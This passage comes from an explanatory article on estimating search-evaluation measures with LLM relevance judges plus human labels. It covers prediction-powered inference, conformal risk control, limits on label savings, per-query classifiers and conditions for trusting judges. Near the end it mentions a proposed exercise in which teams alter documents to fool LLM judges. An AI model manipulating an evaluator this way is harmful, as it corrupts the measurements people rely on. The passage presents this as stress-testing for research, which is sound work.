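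They also give an example in which about 200 human labels make the interval narrower than 0.1. The judge in that example accepted 30% of the items, but the corrected estimate of the true share is zero, so the interval is cut off at zero. Even with that cutoff, their formula seems to require closer to 360 labels, split evenly between relevant and irrelevant items.

### Prediction-powered inference

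Prediction-powered inference corrects any average, including a mean grade or a mean nDCG. The model labels everything and people label a random sample. The estimate is:

model's mean on everything + mean of (human − model) on the sample

Suppose a model's grades average 1.20 over all passages. On the sample that humans also graded, the human grades average 0.85 and the model's average 1.25. The estimate is 1.20 + (0.85 − 1.25) = 0.80. This is 0.05 lower than the human average because the model's average is 0.05 higher on the sample than over all passages, which suggests that the sample is slightly more relevant than the whole set.

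For the interval, Oosterhuis and colleagues add the uncertainty from the sample to the uncertainty from the full set:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the model's scores / N)

If people graded n = 200 passages and the model graded N = 10,000, with a standard deviation of 0.8 for the human-minus-model differences and 1 for the model's grades, the interval is 0.80 ± 0.11. Human grades alone, also with a standard deviation of 1, would give 0.85 ± 0.14. A judge that is too generous by the same amount on every passage does no harm here, because a constant error adds nothing to the variance. Erratic errors do widen the interval, sometimes beyond what human labels alone would give.

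The method assumes that the sample is random, its items are independent, and the human labels are correct. Passages for the same query are not independent, so 200 labels from four queries provide much less information than 200 from different queries. Oosterhuis and colleagues therefore calculate the search measure for each query and treat each query as one item in the sample.

A sample with the wrong mix of documents also causes bias. Suppose one third of the full set is relevant, but people label a sample that is half relevant. The judge with the 90% and 70% rates accepts 50% of the full set and 60% of the sample, so the estimate is 0.50 + (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.40 instead of 0.33. The error-rate correction still gives 0.33, as Lee and colleagues emphasise, if the judge's error rates are the same in the sample and the full set.

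Oosterhuis and colleagues also propose conformal risk control, which uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to each grade. In the earlier example, a judge gave the grades 0 to 3 probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.25, for an expected relevance of 2.05. Removing 0.15 of probability from the lowest grades and rescaling the rest gives an optimistic estimate of 2.29, while removing it from the highest gives a pessimistic estimate of 1.88. The method uses queries with human labels to set how much to remove from each end, so that the resulting range for the search measure contains the true value often enough. Unlike prediction-powered inference, it can give an interval for a single query.

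Oosterhuis and colleagues tested prediction-powered inference and conformal risk control on BM25's rankings, with 500 random repetitions. A standard bootstrap on human labels alone needed at least 40 labelled queries to reach 95% coverage on the passage data, and did not quite reach it with 100 on Robust. Prediction-powered inference needed fewer than 20 on the passage data and fewer than 40 on Robust, while conformal risk control needed fewer than 30 and fewer than 50, respectively. They conclude that about 30 queries are enough, which looks a little optimistic for Robust.

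Some of that advantage came from wider intervals. On the passage data, prediction-powered inference gave wider intervals than the bootstrap, while conformal risk control gave the narrowest. FLAN-UL2 was already a modest judge in 2024, so a current model should produce narrower intervals. When the researchers deliberately corrupted FLAN-UL2's labels, average coverage stayed at or above 95%, but the intervals widened.

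### How many human labels a judge can save

A tuned version of prediction-powered inference limits the damage from a poor judge by using only part of the adjustment:

human mean on the sample + λ × (model's mean on everything − model's mean on the sample)

In the example with grades, λ = 1 gives 0.80 and λ = 0 gives 0.85, the human mean. The best value depends on how closely the model's scores follow the human ones. The next table compares the methods for the judge with the 90% and 70% rates, when one third of documents are relevant, people label 200 at random and machine labels are unlimited:

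| Method | 95% interval (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | ± 0.095 |
| Human labels only | ± 0.065 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ± 0.063 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (0.53) | ± 0.054 |

The error-rate correction does worse than using the human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate the machine's error rates and ignores how many of the sampled documents were relevant. It makes more sense when a team wants to apply those error rates to new, unlabelled batches.

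Lee and colleagues work out when this correction beats using human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half the items are positive, and about 93% when one in ten is. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

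Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a more general limit in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. With unlimited machine labels, the share of human labels that the best method can save equals the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. For the judge in the table this is 0.32, so 200 human labels combined with machine labels give as precise an estimate as 294 human labels alone. They also show that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the method can save at most half of the human labels. In their experiments on the MMLU knowledge test and a chatbot benchmark, larger savings were rare and appeared only when the best models judged much weaker ones.

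The theorem covers yes-or-no scores, so it is only a guide for nDCG. But the situation it describes is common in search, where a new system may use a model as good as the judge.

Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with a high agreement rate can still rank systems wrongly. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of items could overestimate one system's score by ten points, if all its errors on that system are false acceptances, and underestimate another's by ten, if they are all false rejections. Without further assumptions, it can reliably order only systems whose scores differ by more than 20 points.

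A better system can even score lower than a worse one. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes-or-no items correctly, and two systems answer all of those correctly plus some others. The system that is right on 90% of items agrees with the judge on 90%, while the one that is right on 95% agrees on only 85%. Real systems don't overlap this neatly, but Llama-3-70B, with 79% accuracy on MMLU, mixed up the order of the ten best models as a judge.

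### Training a classifier for each query

Human labels can also be used to train the judge. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier for each query on 64 to 256 labels from one assessor. Each classifier is a small set of extra weights for monoT5, an existing ranking model. It learns what the assessor counts as relevant for that query, then labels documents the assessor never saw.

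They compared the classifiers with five prompted language models, including GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b, on TREC's 2020 passages. Krippendorff's alpha is a chance-corrected measure of agreement, like kappa. The last two columns give the average Spearman correlation between the rankings of systems with machine and human labels for each query:

| Judge | Alpha with human labels | nDCG@10 | nDCG@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
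| Prompted models | 0.32–0.58 | 0.64–0.85 | 0.79–0.87 |
| Classifier, 64 labels | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Classifier, 256 labels | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Giving the prompted models eight labelled examples did not consistently help. The classifiers' advantage was clearly significant at a depth of 50 but not always at a depth of 10.

The result for 256 labels needs caution because the 2020 collection averages only about 210 labelled passages per query, so a training sample that large would use every label for many queries. The version with 64 labels is better evidence because most of the passages were not used to train it. On the Robust collection, which is less like monoT5's original training data, about 25 to 30% of the documents the classifiers marked as relevant were irrelevant.

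High agreement with one assessor includes agreement with that person's mistakes. If the assessor rejected every passage that calls a goldfish "it", a classifier trained on those labels will probably learn to do the same.

Gienapp and colleagues present the classifiers as a way to fill gaps in an existing test collection. The classifiers don't help with a new query that has no labels, where a prompted model may be the only option. They protect against circularity because they contain the assessor's own decisions, which the search systems lack. Using a classifier inside a search system would amount to training on the test data.

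### Conditions for relying on an LLM judge

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, list 14 ways in which evaluation by language models can mislead. They would still accept LLM judgments in a research paper under three conditions:

- Researchers have recently validated the judge against real users' judgments, and they report other, different measures as well.
- The judge has not influenced the development of the systems, and the researchers can show how they prevented leaks.
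- The researchers have measured the judge's likely biases and dealt with them.

Several of their safeguards are easy to adopt. A team can reserve one family of models for evaluation. A trusted organisation can keep some queries hidden so they don't end up in training data. When people check a model's labels, the organisers can deliberately include some wrong ones. Checkers who approve these are probably not reading the documents.

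In her 2026 paper, Dietz requires human material that a model can't guess and a fresh check in every round. She adds that the judge should be independent of the systems it evaluates and should answer narrow questions that people can inspect, instead of giving one overall grade. In tests she ran with Farzi, though, splitting relevance into four criteria did little to improve the ranking of systems.

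Dietz and colleagues propose a yearly exercise in which some teams submit search systems, others submit LLM judges, and others alter documents to try to fool both. People would label fresh results each year, and researchers would use the best judge until the next round. TREC Auto-Judge, which has a similar aim, provides infrastructure for comparing LLM judges with human assessments. In July 2026, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues presented an Auto-Judge benchmark for systems that write answers with citations. Dietz supports using Auto-Judge repeatedly, but not to certify a judge permanently, because a good result applies only to the datasets, human labels and kinds of system tested.
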